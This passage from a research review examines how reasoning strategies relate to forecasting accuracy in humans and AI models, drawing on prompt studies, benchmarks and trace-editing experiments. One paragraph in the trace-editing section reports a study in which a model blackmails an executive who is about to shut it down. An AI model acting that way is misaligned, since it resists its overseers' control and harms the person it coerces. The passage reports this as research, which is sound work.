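Karvetski and colleagues (2026) returned to the Good Judgment data and had GPT-4o score each rationale 0, 1 or 2 on each of sixty patterns. They used a regression to combine the scores into one prediction of accuracy. The prediction correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at r = 0.19, compared with 0.06 for older text measures. For forecasters with at least ten questions in a season, the correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.39.

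Chance outcomes partly cancel out over many questions, which explains some of the rise from 0.19 to 0.51. But the figure for forecasters also reflects anything else that stays the same about a person. In a related comparison across seasons, people's accuracy correlated at 0.55 with the score from their rationales and at 0.52 with the number of times they forecast each question. People who put in more effort may both write better rationales and update more often, and the measure of forecaster accuracy rewards updating.

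These questions date from 2011 to 2015, so GPT-4o's training data could include their outcomes. The team therefore applied the same formula to 42,809 rationales on questions that resolved in the summer of 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ends. The correlations were 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters. The new set had only 24 questions, but its results were close to the original ones even though the questions differed in subject and format. Memory of the outcomes therefore can't explain most of the association.

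The score is better at spotting poor forecasts than at picking out excellent ones. When the team sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by score, accuracy improved by 0.09 Brier points between the lowest group and the third lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Extreme confidence and confirmation bias counted most heavily against a forecast, and a rationale that matched the stated probability counted most in its favor. These weights may explain the difference, because careless forecasts often fail these tests but a forecast can pass them without special insight.

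For forecasters, accuracy kept improving further up the scale. Ranking people by their average score also improved the pooled forecast.

Human raters responded to different features. Other forecasters had rated 5,190 of the rationales for usefulness, and their ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the model-based score. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), although length correlated with accuracy at −0.03. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o, because it saw the probability and could check whether the rationale matched it, while the raters saw only the text. For single forecasts on the 2025 questions, the ratings did slightly better than the score (0.19 against 0.16), but they again followed length most closely.

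### Base rates, decomposition and other views among the sixty

Statistical reasoning, the pattern that covers base rates, appeared in 19% of rationales, while reasoning about causes appeared in 77%. In the regression, statistical reasoning had a weight of only 0.001 for both forecasts and forecasters. The match between rationale and probability had a weight of 0.023 for forecasts and 0.046 for forecasters.

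Base rates can still be related to accuracy despite their small weight, because the regression measures what a pattern adds once the others are known, and several of the sixty patterns overlap. For example, GPT-4o marked "inside view" when a forecaster considered only the case at hand and ignored past events. That pattern had one of the largest negative weights for forecasters (−0.027), so the regression may capture the effect of base rates through their absence instead of their presence.

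The use of base rates may predict a forecaster's overall accuracy better than it predicts the accuracy of a single forecast. In the 2026 study, the older word-based measure of comparison classes correlated at 0.28 with a forecaster's accuracy, but at no more than 0.03 with the accuracy of a single forecast. The first correlation is at least nine times the second, whereas for the combined score the ratio is less than three. Part of the difference could come from measurement error, since a word-based classifier makes many mistakes on one short rationale and fewer when its results are averaged over many. But people who habitually use base rates may also be better forecasters for other reasons. Neither study compares rationales by the same person with and without a base rate, which would help to separate these explanations.

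GPT-4o found decomposition in fewer than 1% of rationales, so the team dropped it from the analysis. The median rationale had 35 words, which leaves little room to split a question into parts, estimate each and combine the estimates.

The regression assigned no weight to dialectical reasoning or scenario reasoning (describing several possible futures). This is consistent with the positive correlation for dialectical reasoning in 2022, which was measured for that habit alone. A forecaster who considers opposing evidence is also less likely to show confirmation bias or oversimplify, and the regression did assign weight to those patterns.

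The Good Judgment Project also offers some evidence about cause, because it assigned training at random. The course covered base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding common biases. The 2026 study compared 214 new forecasters who took the course with 199 who had no training. The trained group scored higher on statistical reasoning and four other patterns, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. With groups of this size, training could plausibly have raised or lowered accuracy by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. In the larger sample from 2022, trained forecasters used more comparison classes and were slightly more accurate. Even a clear benefit would not show that learning about base rates caused it, since the course taught several things at once.

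### What the best AI forecaster emphasises

FutureSearch, a company that builds research and forecasting agents, compared the rationales of AI forecasters in a similar way. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) introduced Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. Each question comes with about 10,000 stored web pages, so an agent can research it as if the outcome were still unknown.

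The team built a reference agent that was more accurate than any single model, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank ten dimensions of reasoning by how prominent each was in a rationale. The dimensions come from a checklist the Good Judgment Project used for training. The table shows how often some of them ranked in the top three.

| | Reference agent | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
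| Brier score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Pre-mortem | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Comparison classes | 38.9% | 34.1% | 36.5% | 24.4% |
| Mathematical models | 22.6% | 26.5% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Hunting for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |

In a *pre-mortem*, a forecaster imagines that the forecast was wrong and asks what the most likely reason is. "Other perspectives" here means looking for blind spots. Both appeared about four times as often in the reference agent's top three as in that of Opus 4.6, the best single model, while comparison classes appeared only slightly more often. Liptay and colleagues conclude that better forecasters are more aware of the limits of their knowledge.

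The ranking method exaggerates these differences because it counts exactly three dimensions for every rationale. Hunting for information ranks in the top three in 94.3% of Opus's rationales but only 38.0% of the reference agent's. The agent's other dimensions therefore get about 56 more top-three places per 100 rationales, even if the agent uses them no more than Opus does.

The reference agent also writes its rationales in a structured form that the other agents don't use. Expert forecasters judged that this made the comparison unrealistic on two dimensions, hunting for information and "adjust and update". Liptay and colleagues left both out of their main chart but still based its scores on ranks among all ten dimensions. A rough correction is to count only the top-three places held by the other eight. Pre-mortems then account for 15% of the reference agent's places and 5% of Opus's, and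 other perspectives account for 8% and 3%. Comparison classes account for 15% and 17%, so the reference agent's small lead over Opus on that dimension becomes a small deficit.

The gap for pre-mortems remains after the correction, but the structured form could still explain it. If the form includes a prompt for reasons the forecast might be wrong, the rationale will contain a pre-mortem whether or not that pre-mortem affects the probability.

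The reference agent's accuracy may also come from something other than the strategies in its rationales. The team's methods for improving accuracy included averaging several runs and giving agents forecasts on related questions. Averaging four runs from three models improved the Brier score from 0.130 to 0.125 without changing how the models reasoned. This improvement is more than a third of the reference agent's lead over Opus.

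The study compares four forecasters, but doesn't test whether an agent forecasts better when its rationale includes a pre-mortem. The three single models offer little evidence that it does. Pre-mortems were more prominent for GPT-5.4 than for Gemini, although GPT-5.4 was less accurate. Comparing one agent's rationales on the same question would be a better test, and the benchmark allows this because agents can repeat a question with the same evidence.

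Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, had agents draw a graph of the events that might cause an outcome. Correct forecasts came with graphs that included more of the events that later proved important. But when agents could already search for evidence, adding the graph lowered their accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%. The association between these graphs and correct forecasts may partly reflect hindsight, because Chi and colleagues identified the important events after the outcome was known, and an agent that expects the right outcome will naturally list events that lead to it.

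### When base rates mislead

Expert forecasters also reviewed 130 of Opus's forecasts on Bench to the Future 2. About half were its least accurate forecasts, and the rest were those where it did worst relative to the reference agent. The experts found significant reasoning errors in 24 of the 130. One kind of error was applying a base rate too strictly after something had disrupted the process behind it. Another was reaching a good forecast and then retreating to a more conservative starting estimate.

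In one case, the question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. The house had repeatedly scheduled the bill that year without voting on it, and Opus gave it a 30% chance. But Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, which gave the government a reason to pass the bill quickly. The reference agent recognised this and forecast 70%. The house approved the bill 12 days before the summit. When Opus answered the question again, it found information about COP30 but still gave only 35%.

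The other published case concerns whether a Nigerian union of university staff would call a new strike before the end of the year. The union had just begun a two-week strike, and the new one had to last at least a week. Opus forecast 72%, partly because earlier warning strikes had usually led to indefinite ones. The reference agent forecast 30%, partly because the union usually gave the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike. The union signed an agreement and no new strike followed, so Opus had a Brier score of 0.52 and the reference agent had 0.09.

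Both agents in the Nigerian case relied on what the union had done before. Opus also listed evidence against a strike, including progress in the negotiations. A judge model that recorded only whether strategies were present could mark both rationales as using base rates and considering opposing views. It would miss the important differences between them, in which past pattern each agent used and how much weight it gave to the evidence against that pattern.

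The review can't show that base rates reduce accuracy on average, because the experts looked only at forecasts that had gone badly. If base rates improved 90 forecasts and spoiled 10, the experts would see mainly the 10. The review also doesn't report how many of the 24 errors involved base rates. But it does identify a situation in which a model should be cautious about using them, which a correlation across all questions would not reveal.

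### What bot makers report

After its Spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, Metaculus asked the bots' builders which strategies they used. It compared the answers with each bot's average score relative to other bots on the same questions. Only bots with at least 100 scored questions counted, and 41 of those had answers about strategies. The intervals in the table are calculated from the correlations and the number of bots.

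| Strategy | Correlation with score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Researching sub-questions | +0.24 | −0.07 to +0.51 |
| Explicit base rates | +0.02 | −0.29 to +0.33 |
| Self-critique | −0.07 | −0.37 to +0.24 |
| Scenario analysis | −0.10 | −0.40 to +0.21 |

All four intervals include zero, but they also include correlations as large as those for people. If explicit base rates had a true correlation of 0.2 with bots' scores, a survey of 41 bots would find a significant result (p < 0.05) only about one time in four. The result for base rates therefore rules out a strong association in either direction, but not a moderate one.

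Metaculus tested 33 features, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, four had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one or two: using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (+0.42), checking similar questions or prediction markets (+0.34), reading web pages directly (+0.33) and spending more hours on development (+0.32). Some of these associations are probably real, but the survey can't show which. The GPT-5.4 result is a reason for caution, because that model was less accurate than Opus 4.6 on Bench to the Future 2.

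Self-reports add another source of error. In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. Karvetski and colleagues (2022) found that these reports correlated with accuracy at 0.15, while the word-based measure for the same people correlated with accuracy at 0.33. The two measures correlated at only 0.29. Bot makers may report more accurately than people who recall their own thinking. But they answered for the bot as a whole, so the survey doesn't show how often or how well the bot used the strategy.

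A "no" for base rates is especially hard to interpret because Metaculus counted them only if the bot estimated them explicitly and rigorously. Models often use base rates unprompted. On Bench to the Future 2, comparison classes ranked among the top three dimensions in 24–37% of rationales from the single models, whose prompt contained no forecasting advice. Many bots in the "no" group probably used base rates too, which would make the strategy look less useful than it is.

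The choice of model is also a likely confounder. In 2025, Metaculus reported that its own simple bots, which run one search and one short prompt, had ranked in the top six for four quarters in a row when they used the newest models. It concluded that the model mattered more than the system around it. After the Fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that the surrounding system makes a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model. Both conclusions could be true, because the choice of model can't explain differences between bots whose models are equally good. But in a survey that mixes stronger and weaker models, a strategy may seem to help because the bots that used it happened to have stronger models.

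According to Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026*, many bot makers lack the means to run extensive controlled comparisons, and some of their advice is closer to speculation.

### How people and models compare

The human and AI results agree on less than the shared names of the strategies suggest.

| Strategy | People | AI forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | More common among accurate forecasters, but little or no link with single forecasts | Similar prominence in strong and weaker agents, no clear link in the survey |
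| Decomposition | Too rare to test | Weakly positive in the survey, but possibly zero |
| Opposing views | Positive alone, nothing added to other patterns | More prominent in the best agent, but with a different definition |
| Scenarios | Nothing added to other patterns | No clear link in the survey |
| Questioning the forecast | Confirmation bias and extreme confidence go with poor forecasts | Pre-mortems more prominent in the best agent, no clear link for self-critique |

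For base rates, part of the difference may come from how often forecasters use them. Fewer than one in five human rationales included statistical reasoning, so using it set a forecaster apart. If most AI forecasters already use base rates, using them can't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones, and the choice of comparison class matters more. The cases from Brazil and Nigeria fit this explanation, but two cases can't establish it. Telling models to use base rates has not clearly helped. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a prompt to start with a base rate had no statistically reliable effect, and a longer prompt with forecasting advice left Opus's score on Bench to the Future 2 unchanged at 0.131.

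The survey's result for decomposition may reflect research more than reasoning. Metaculus asked whether a bot generated sub-questions *and researched them*, which adds new information as well as dividing the problem. Splitting a question without looking anything up could have a quite different effect. Reading web pages and checking prediction markets also add information, and their correlations were higher. Bots whose makers had put more effort into reasoning than into research tended to score lower (−0.26), though this could also be chance. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* advises bot makers to concentrate on research features.

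The findings on other views are also hard to combine. Dialectical reasoning means weighing evidence that points both ways, as Opus did in the Nigerian case. The "other perspectives" dimension means finding something the forecast has overlooked, such as the climate summit in the Brazilian case. A forecaster can weigh conflicting evidence thoroughly without finding anything the forecast has overlooked.

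Pre-mortems and self-critique are similar strategies, but only the use of pre-mortems was associated with accuracy. Chance could explain the difference, since the interval for self-critique is wide. Timing may also matter. A critique can improve a forecast only if the model revises its probability in response, and a model that has already settled on a number may write a convincing list of risks without changing it.

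Forecasting differs most clearly from mathematics in how confidence relates to accuracy. Expressing doubt tends to go with wrong answers in mathematics, whereas extreme confidence is one of the strongest signs of a poor human forecast. The Brier score helps to explain why. Raising a forecast from 80% to 95% improves the score by 0.04 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.26 if it doesn't. The 95% forecast therefore improves the expected score only if the event's true probability is above 87.5%, and few questions in a geopolitical tournament justify that much certainty early on.

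## Asking a model to use a strategy

The most direct way to test whether a strategy helps is to tell a model to use it. A researcher gives a model the same questions with and without an instruction such as "start from a base rate" and compares the accuracy of the two sets of answers. Neither a question's difficulty nor an early mistake in the reasoning can affect which traces get the instruction.

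This experiment measures the effect of the *instruction*. A model may not follow it, or may already have been using the strategy, so estimating the effect of the strategy also requires knowing how much the instruction changed its use.

### From the instruction to the strategy

If researchers label the strategy in both sets of traces, they can estimate its effect by dividing one change by the other:

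Implied effect = (accuracy with instruction − accuracy without) / (use with instruction − use without)

Suppose an instruction to verify raises the share of traces with verification from 30% to 80%, and accuracy rises from 60% to 62%. The instruction added verification to half of the traces, so the 2-point overall gain implies that accuracy in those traces rose by an average of 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. This instrumental-variable estimate doesn't cover the 30% of traces in which the model would have verified anyway, or the 20% in which it didn't verify even when instructed. It also assumes that the instruction never made the model drop verification.

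The formula works only if the instruction affects accuracy through the strategy alone. Added length can easily break this assumption. Suppose the instruction also makes traces 200 words longer, and 200 extra words of any kind of reasoning would raise accuracy by 1.5 points. Verification then accounts for only 0.5 of the 2 points, and its effect is 1 point instead of 4. A third set of traces, generated with an instruction to write 200 more words and no mention of verification, could reveal this. If those traces reach 61.5% accuracy and still use verification 30% of the time, the corrected estimate is (62 − 61.5) / (80 − 30), or 1 point.

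Labelling errors inflate this estimate, whereas they shrink lift. If a judge mislabels one trace in five at random, a true rise in the use of verification from 30% to 80% is measured as a rise from 38% to 68%. Dividing by this smaller change increases the implied effect from 4 points to 6.7. The estimate is also easily distorted when a model already uses a strategy almost everywhere. If use rises only from 90% to 95%, a chance difference of 1 point in accuracy produces an implied effect of 20 points.

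Most published experiments report how an instruction changed accuracy, but not how much it changed the model's use of the strategy. If accuracy doesn't change, the strategy may be useless, or the model may have ignored the instruction or not needed it. Nyandwi and colleagues' prompt for three high-lift behaviours raised accuracy on two benchmarks, but the result can't show which behaviour helped.

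### Thirty-eight forecasting prompts

The main test in forecasting is *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, which Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues published in June 2025. They tested 38 prompts on four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B), using 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability in a fixed format. Most of the other 37 added a sentence or two to it, and none included research on the question.

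The table shows how much some of the prompts changed the Brier score compared with the control. Negative numbers mean better forecasts, and each change has a standard error of about 0.005.

| Strategy | What the prompt asked for | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | How many of 100 similar cases would end in "yes" | −0.014 |
| Base rates | Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 |
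| Decomposition | Split the question by time | −0.008 |
| Decomposition | Split the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Alternatives | List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Alternatives | Imagine different scenarios | −0.007 |
| Verification | Criticise the forecast | −0.004 |
| None named | Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| None named | Repeat the question first | −0.006 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior and update it | +0.030 |
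| Several answers | Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

Only the last two prompts differed significantly from the control after correction for the number of tests, and both made forecasts worse. The better of the two base-rate prompts has a p-value of about 0.01 before correction and 0.13 after. (The paper gives 0.77, apparently because the team applied the correction twice.) In a simpler analysis, both base-rate prompts were significantly better than the control, but that analysis wrongly treated four models' answers to the same question as independent.

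Even if the improvement is real, base rates may not have caused it. The prompt to start from a historical frequency did exactly as well as the prompt to reason step by step, which named no strategy. Repeating the question gave about half the improvement. The control prompt didn't ask for reasoning, so part of the gain may come from writing something before the answer, as in the example of added length. All 37 prompts also share one set of control answers, and if those happened to be slightly less accurate than usual, every prompt would look better than it is.

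The study doesn't rule out a useful effect either. The 95% interval for the historical-frequency prompt, uncorrected for multiple tests, runs from an improvement of almost zero to one of about 0.021. An improvement of 0.011 would equal the gap between the reference agent and the best single model on Bench to the Future 2. For decomposition, even the direction of the effect is unclear, because it depends on how the prompt told the model to split the question.

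A second experiment tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions, including combinations of the more promising prompts and others from published work and automatic prompt generators. It also added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts improved accuracy significantly. If the two base-rate prompts had independent benefits, combining them should have improved the score by about 0.025, but it improved by only 0.004. The two instructions may largely duplicate each other, or their earlier results may have been partly luck.

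### Bolder forecasts without better information

Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior probability and revises it as evidence comes in. This is nearly the same as starting with a base rate and adjusting it, yet the two prompts moved the score in opposite directions. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning.

The forecasts they report support this suspicion. For a forecast f and an outcome o, the Brier score can be split into three terms:

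(f − o)² = 0.25 + (f − 0.5)² − 2(f − 0.5)(o − 0.5)

The squared term is the penalty for moving away from 50%, and it applies whether or not the event happens. The last term is the reward for moving in the right direction. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the average penalty was about 0.036 with the control prompt and 0.063 with the Bayesian one, a rise of 0.027. The Brier score worsened by almost the same amount (0.030, or 0.025 in the simpler analysis), so the reward barely changed. The forecasts moved further from 50% without getting better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. Step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts further from 50%, which raised the penalty by 0.017, but it improved the score because the reward rose by more.

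Models might do better if a program handled the arithmetic. Murphy tested this on evidence that an agent had already collected for 80 questions. After each search, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen (r₁) and if it were not (r₀). A program then applied Bayes' rule:

New log-odds = old log-odds + α × ln[(r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5)]

With ratings of 8 and 4 and α = 1, a forecast of 50% rises to 65%. If five articles repeat the same fact and each gets these ratings, the forecast reaches 96%, although the last four add nothing new. Setting α below 1 reduces this double counting. With α = 0.35, the five articles raise the forecast to 75%.

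The best explicit version had a mean Brier score of about 0.117 (lower is better), compared with 0.136 for the starting estimates and 0.088 for the agent's own informal updating. Murphy chose α on the same 80 questions, which gave the explicit method an advantage. The arithmetic was correct, so the explicit method probably did worse than informal updating because of the ratings or how it handled overlapping evidence. A Bayesian prompt also leaves those judgements to the model.

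### Prompts that raise probabilities

A prompt can change the Brier score without changing how well a model tells likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose one of four events happens. A forecaster who gives all four a 25% chance scores 0.1875, and one who gives all four a 40% chance scores 0.21. Neither forecaster distinguishes between the events, but the second scores worse because most of them didn't happen.

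This complicates the results of *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024), which turned several habits of good human forecasters into prompts for PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022. The model made forecasts as of 1 August 2022 for 78 events from a prediction market among Google employees. About a quarter of the events happened.

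| Prompt | All events | Events that happened | Events that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 |
| Base rates | 0.156 | 0.455 | 0.053 |
| Decomposition | 0.190 | 0.238 | 0.173 |
| Both sides | 0.155 | 0.341 | 0.091 |
| Average of several personas | 0.171 | 0.218 | 0.154 |

Every strategy in the table had a worse overall score than the basic prompt, which also beat the human market (0.133). Pratt and colleagues attribute this to PaLM 2's general tendency to give low probabilities, which score well when most of the events don't happen. They argue that the strategy prompts raised these probabilities.

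Two further tests support the idea. In the first, asking for a rationale before the forecast consistently raised the probabilities, although the request named no strategy. The second reversed the questions, for example by asking whether a candidate would *not* become president. The model's average probability for the original events was 25% when it answered the original questions and 40% when it answered the reversed ones, so it evidently gave low probabilities to whatever it was asked about.

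The explanation fits decomposition and personas, which improved the scores for events that happened and worsened them for events that didn't, as higher probabilities would. It fits considering both sides less well, because that strategy made forecasts worse for events that didn't happen without improving the others. It doesn't fit the base-rate prompt at all. That prompt barely changed the score for events that didn't happen and made forecasts much worse for those that did, so it must have lowered the probabilities of at least some of the events that happened. Perhaps the model compared unusual events with past cases that rarely ended in "yes".

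To correct for the many events that didn't happen, Pratt and colleagues also calculated a weighted score that gives them the same total weight as the events that did. On this score, the personas did slightly better than the basic prompt (0.186 against 0.196), while decomposition remained slightly worse (0.205) and base rates did worst (0.254). But the weighted score favours high probabilities. If a quarter of events happen and a forecaster can't tell them apart, they should forecast 25% for each, yet that gets a worse score (0.3125) than forecasting 50% (0.25). It would be safer to check whether events that happened received higher probabilities than events that didn't, because raising every forecast by the same amount doesn't change their order.

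### Newer models and agents

Good prompting can still matter for models more recent than PaLM 2, GPT-4o and o1. In 2026, Liptay and colleagues compared a simple prompt with an elaborate one that included forecasting tips. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received research summaries prepared in advance, its Brier score was 0.141 with the simple prompt and 0.129 with the elaborate one. This improvement of 0.012 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.018) is at least as large as the gain from replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with 3.1 when both used the elaborate prompt (0.138 to 0.129).

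When Opus 4.6 did its own research, however, the elaborate prompt made no difference. An agent that plans its own searches may already do much of what the tips recommend, or Opus may need less advice than Gemini. The two comparisons differ in both the model and the source of the research, so they don't show which explanation is right. The elaborate prompt also combined several tips, and Liptay and colleagues warn that telling an agent to pay attention to a factor doesn't ensure that it will.

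An *ablation* removes one component of a system and measures how the results change. Murphy did this with a form in which his agent records a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and open questions after each search. Filling it in makes the agent consider both sides and keep its estimate up to date. On questions from prediction markets, the form improved the Brier score of Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 0.045 to 0.025 and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 0.044 to 0.028. GPT-5.4's score went from 0.038 to 0.041, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions about data series such as share prices or temperatures, the form made little difference for any of the three models.

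The form could also have helped in ways other than getting models to weigh both sides. With the form, the two Gemini models gave much more similar forecasts across repeated runs on the same market question, while GPT-5.4's forecasts became slightly less similar. The form may therefore work partly by keeping a long search on track, or it may lead to better search queries, though Murphy couldn't test whether it improved the queries.

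In an earlier ablation with another model, Kimi K2.5, the form's large apparent benefit was misleading because it reflected recovery from failed runs as well as the quality of the forecasts. The agent submitted a forecast in 82.4% of its runs on market questions with the form, but in only 6.2% without it. Murphy's system recorded a forecast of 50% for failed runs without the form, whereas failed runs with it could fall back on the latest estimate. Murphy left this gain out of the main results.

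Murphy also gave the agent base rates in the prompt, stating how often each type of data question had resolved "yes" in the past, for example 42% for economic series from the US Federal Reserve's database. This had a negligible effect, which Murphy attributes to the agent's ability to find better data itself. If so, base-rate prompts should help most when a model has no research tools, as in the 38-prompt experiment, but the benefit was uncertain even there.

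### Handing a strategy to another solver

A strategy helps only a solver that can carry it out, a condition known as *strategy executability*. If e is the chance that a model executes a suggested strategy properly, its accuracy with the strategy is:

Accuracy = e × (accuracy if executed) + (1 − e) × (accuracy if attempted but botched)

Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time when it executes a strategy well and 20% of the time when it tries the strategy but executes it badly. A strong model that executes it well in 80% of attempts would get 76% of answers right. If it gets 60% with its own method, suggesting the strategy raises its accuracy by 16 points. A weak model that executes it well in only 30% of attempts would get 41% right. If it gets 45% with its own method, the same suggestion lowers its accuracy by 4 points. The strategy would look excellent in the strong model's correct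 traces, but we couldn't tell from them how often the weak model could execute it.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave models instructions based on such correlations. For each of 11 problem types, they identified a sequence of reasoning elements associated with correct answers. In successful traces on dilemmas, for example, the model first separates the competing positions, then generates possible resolutions, then works out the consequences of each. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each sequence into written guidance, which they placed before the problem. They tested 15 open-weight models on 50 problems of each type, half of which the model being tested had previously got right and half wrong.

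The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points. The three groups reflect the models' accuracy without guidance.

| Models | All types | Dilemmas | Algorithmic problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +5.3 | +18.8 | +1.2 | −4.0 |
| Middling | +1.0 | +8.0 | +3.2 | −6.0 |
| Weak | −3.6 | +3.2 | −3.6 | −7.2 |

Li and colleagues suggest that following a multi-stage plan while solving the problem is itself demanding, so weaker models lose more from the disruption than they gain from the plan. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters lost the most, 9.5 and 13.1 points. But size doesn't fully explain the results, since among models with 7 billion parameters, Olmo-3-7B gained 6.7 points and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output lost 8.0.

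The guidance lowered average accuracy on logic problems in all three groups, even though it came from sequences associated with correct answers on those problems. Weak execution may partly explain the drop. Models may also follow such a sequence mainly when they have already worked out how to solve the problem, in which case telling them to follow it wouldn't help them find a solution.

The large gain on dilemmas may not reflect better reasoning. The grading of open-ended problems like these partly rewarded similarity to a response by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the guidance, so the guidance may only have made responses more like Claude's in structure and emphasis. Claude wrote the guidance from the type of problem and the sequence of elements, so it couldn't include the answer to a particular dilemma. Similarity to Claude is much less of a concern on problems with checkable answers,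 where the strong models' gains ranged from 1.2 points on algorithmic problems to 9.2 on problems that require applying rules. But part of these gains could come from receiving any careful instructions, since the team compared the guidance only with no guidance.

Strategies that help people can also fail to help models. The second experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues included a prompt written by superforecasters. It asks the model to think of two or three statements that would make the event more or less likely if they were true, give new odds for each case, and combine them into a final forecast. The prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023, the only significant change among the 18 prompts. An experienced forecaster may know which conditions matter and how strongly, but a model that hasn't done research has to make up both. The average forecast with this prompt was exactly 50%, whereas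 each model's average across all the prompts was between about 41% and 45%.

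## Deleting, replacing and resampling parts of a trace

A prompt affects the whole trace, so researchers can rarely use one to tell what a single step contributed. They get closer by changing one part of a trace that a model has already written and having the model continue or answer from there. Everything before the edit stays the same, so an early mistake can't distort the comparison, as it can when researchers compare finished traces on the same question.

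### Four operations

In the invented central bank forecast, the model checks its sum: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. Researchers can test the effect of this check in four ways.

| Operation | Applied to the check | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Take the line out | Does the result depend on having this line in the text? |
| Corrupting | Change 0.32 to 0.42 | Does the model use the line's content? |
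| Resampling | Cut the trace before the line and let the model write on, many times | What difference did it make that the model wrote this line and not another? |
| Blocking | Prevent the model from writing "I check" | Does the model need these words to do the check? |

A step may matter in one test but not in another. The model may write a deleted check again or correct a corrupted number. If it can't write "I check", it may still do the same sum.

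Resampling is the closest of the four to a randomised trial. Once the text so far is fixed, only chance determines which sentence the model writes next, so nothing earlier can explain a difference in what follows. But the sampled sentences differ in content as well as strategy. If "wait, the February figure comes out after the meeting" improves the forecast, the reason could be the information about the date rather than the backtracking.

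### Edits the model would not have written

An unnatural edit can lower accuracy by itself. If someone deletes the decomposition from the forecast, the check that follows multiplies numbers that are no longer in the trace before it. The model may then go wrong because the text is incoherent, even if it would have done well in a trace that never used decomposition.

Unnatural edits can also make a step look less important than it is, because the model may ignore them. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and *off-policy* if not. They used a fictional scenario in which a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. They inserted sentences expressing sentiments such as doubt or ethical concern into traces that led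 to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces hardly changed how often the model blackmailed the executive. Sentences with similar meanings that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases preventing blackmail altogether.

In mathematics, by contrast, 32.3% of the model's own resampled sentences had no apparent effect on what it wrote next, compared with only 9.2% of the handwritten ones. In the blackmail scenario, the figures were 11.4% and 24.5%, respectively. So a researcher can't assume that unnatural edits always overstate or always understate the effect of changing a sentence.

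### Changing an answer and making it right

Several of these studies measure how much a step changes the model's answer, and not whether it makes the answer correct. A common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between two sets of answers:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

Here P(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the original step, and Q(a) is the share with it. The divergence is zero if the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. The divergence is 0.18 for a step that raises accuracy from 30% to 60%, and 0.19 for a step that lowers it from 60% to 30%. A step that moves the model from one wrong answer to another can also have a large divergence without changing accuracy.

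### Removing failed attempts from wrong traces

Feng and colleagues did measure correctness when they removed abandoned attempts from incorrect traces. They used 160 traces by GPT-oss-120B in addition to the 80 by DeepSeek-R1, and tested the last failed attempt in each trace as well as the first. They added a third condition, replacing the attempt with a short summary. The table shows the share of continuations that were correct.

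| | Attempt kept | Attempt removed | Attempt summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed attempt | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed attempt | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed attempt | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed attempt | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing failed attempts from the trace raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that these attempts bias the reasoning that follows, even after the model abandons them.

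The choice of traces weakens this conclusion, because all of them had ended in a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success at some point in a trace. The next stretch of text raises that chance to 50% half of the time and lowers it to 10% half of the time, so on average it does no harm. But most wrong answers come from the traces where the chance fell. Among traces that end wrong, the average chance after the stretch is only 24.3%, and going back to the starting point appears to gain 5.7 points. In general:

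Average chance after the stretch, given a wrong answer = v − Var / (1 − v)

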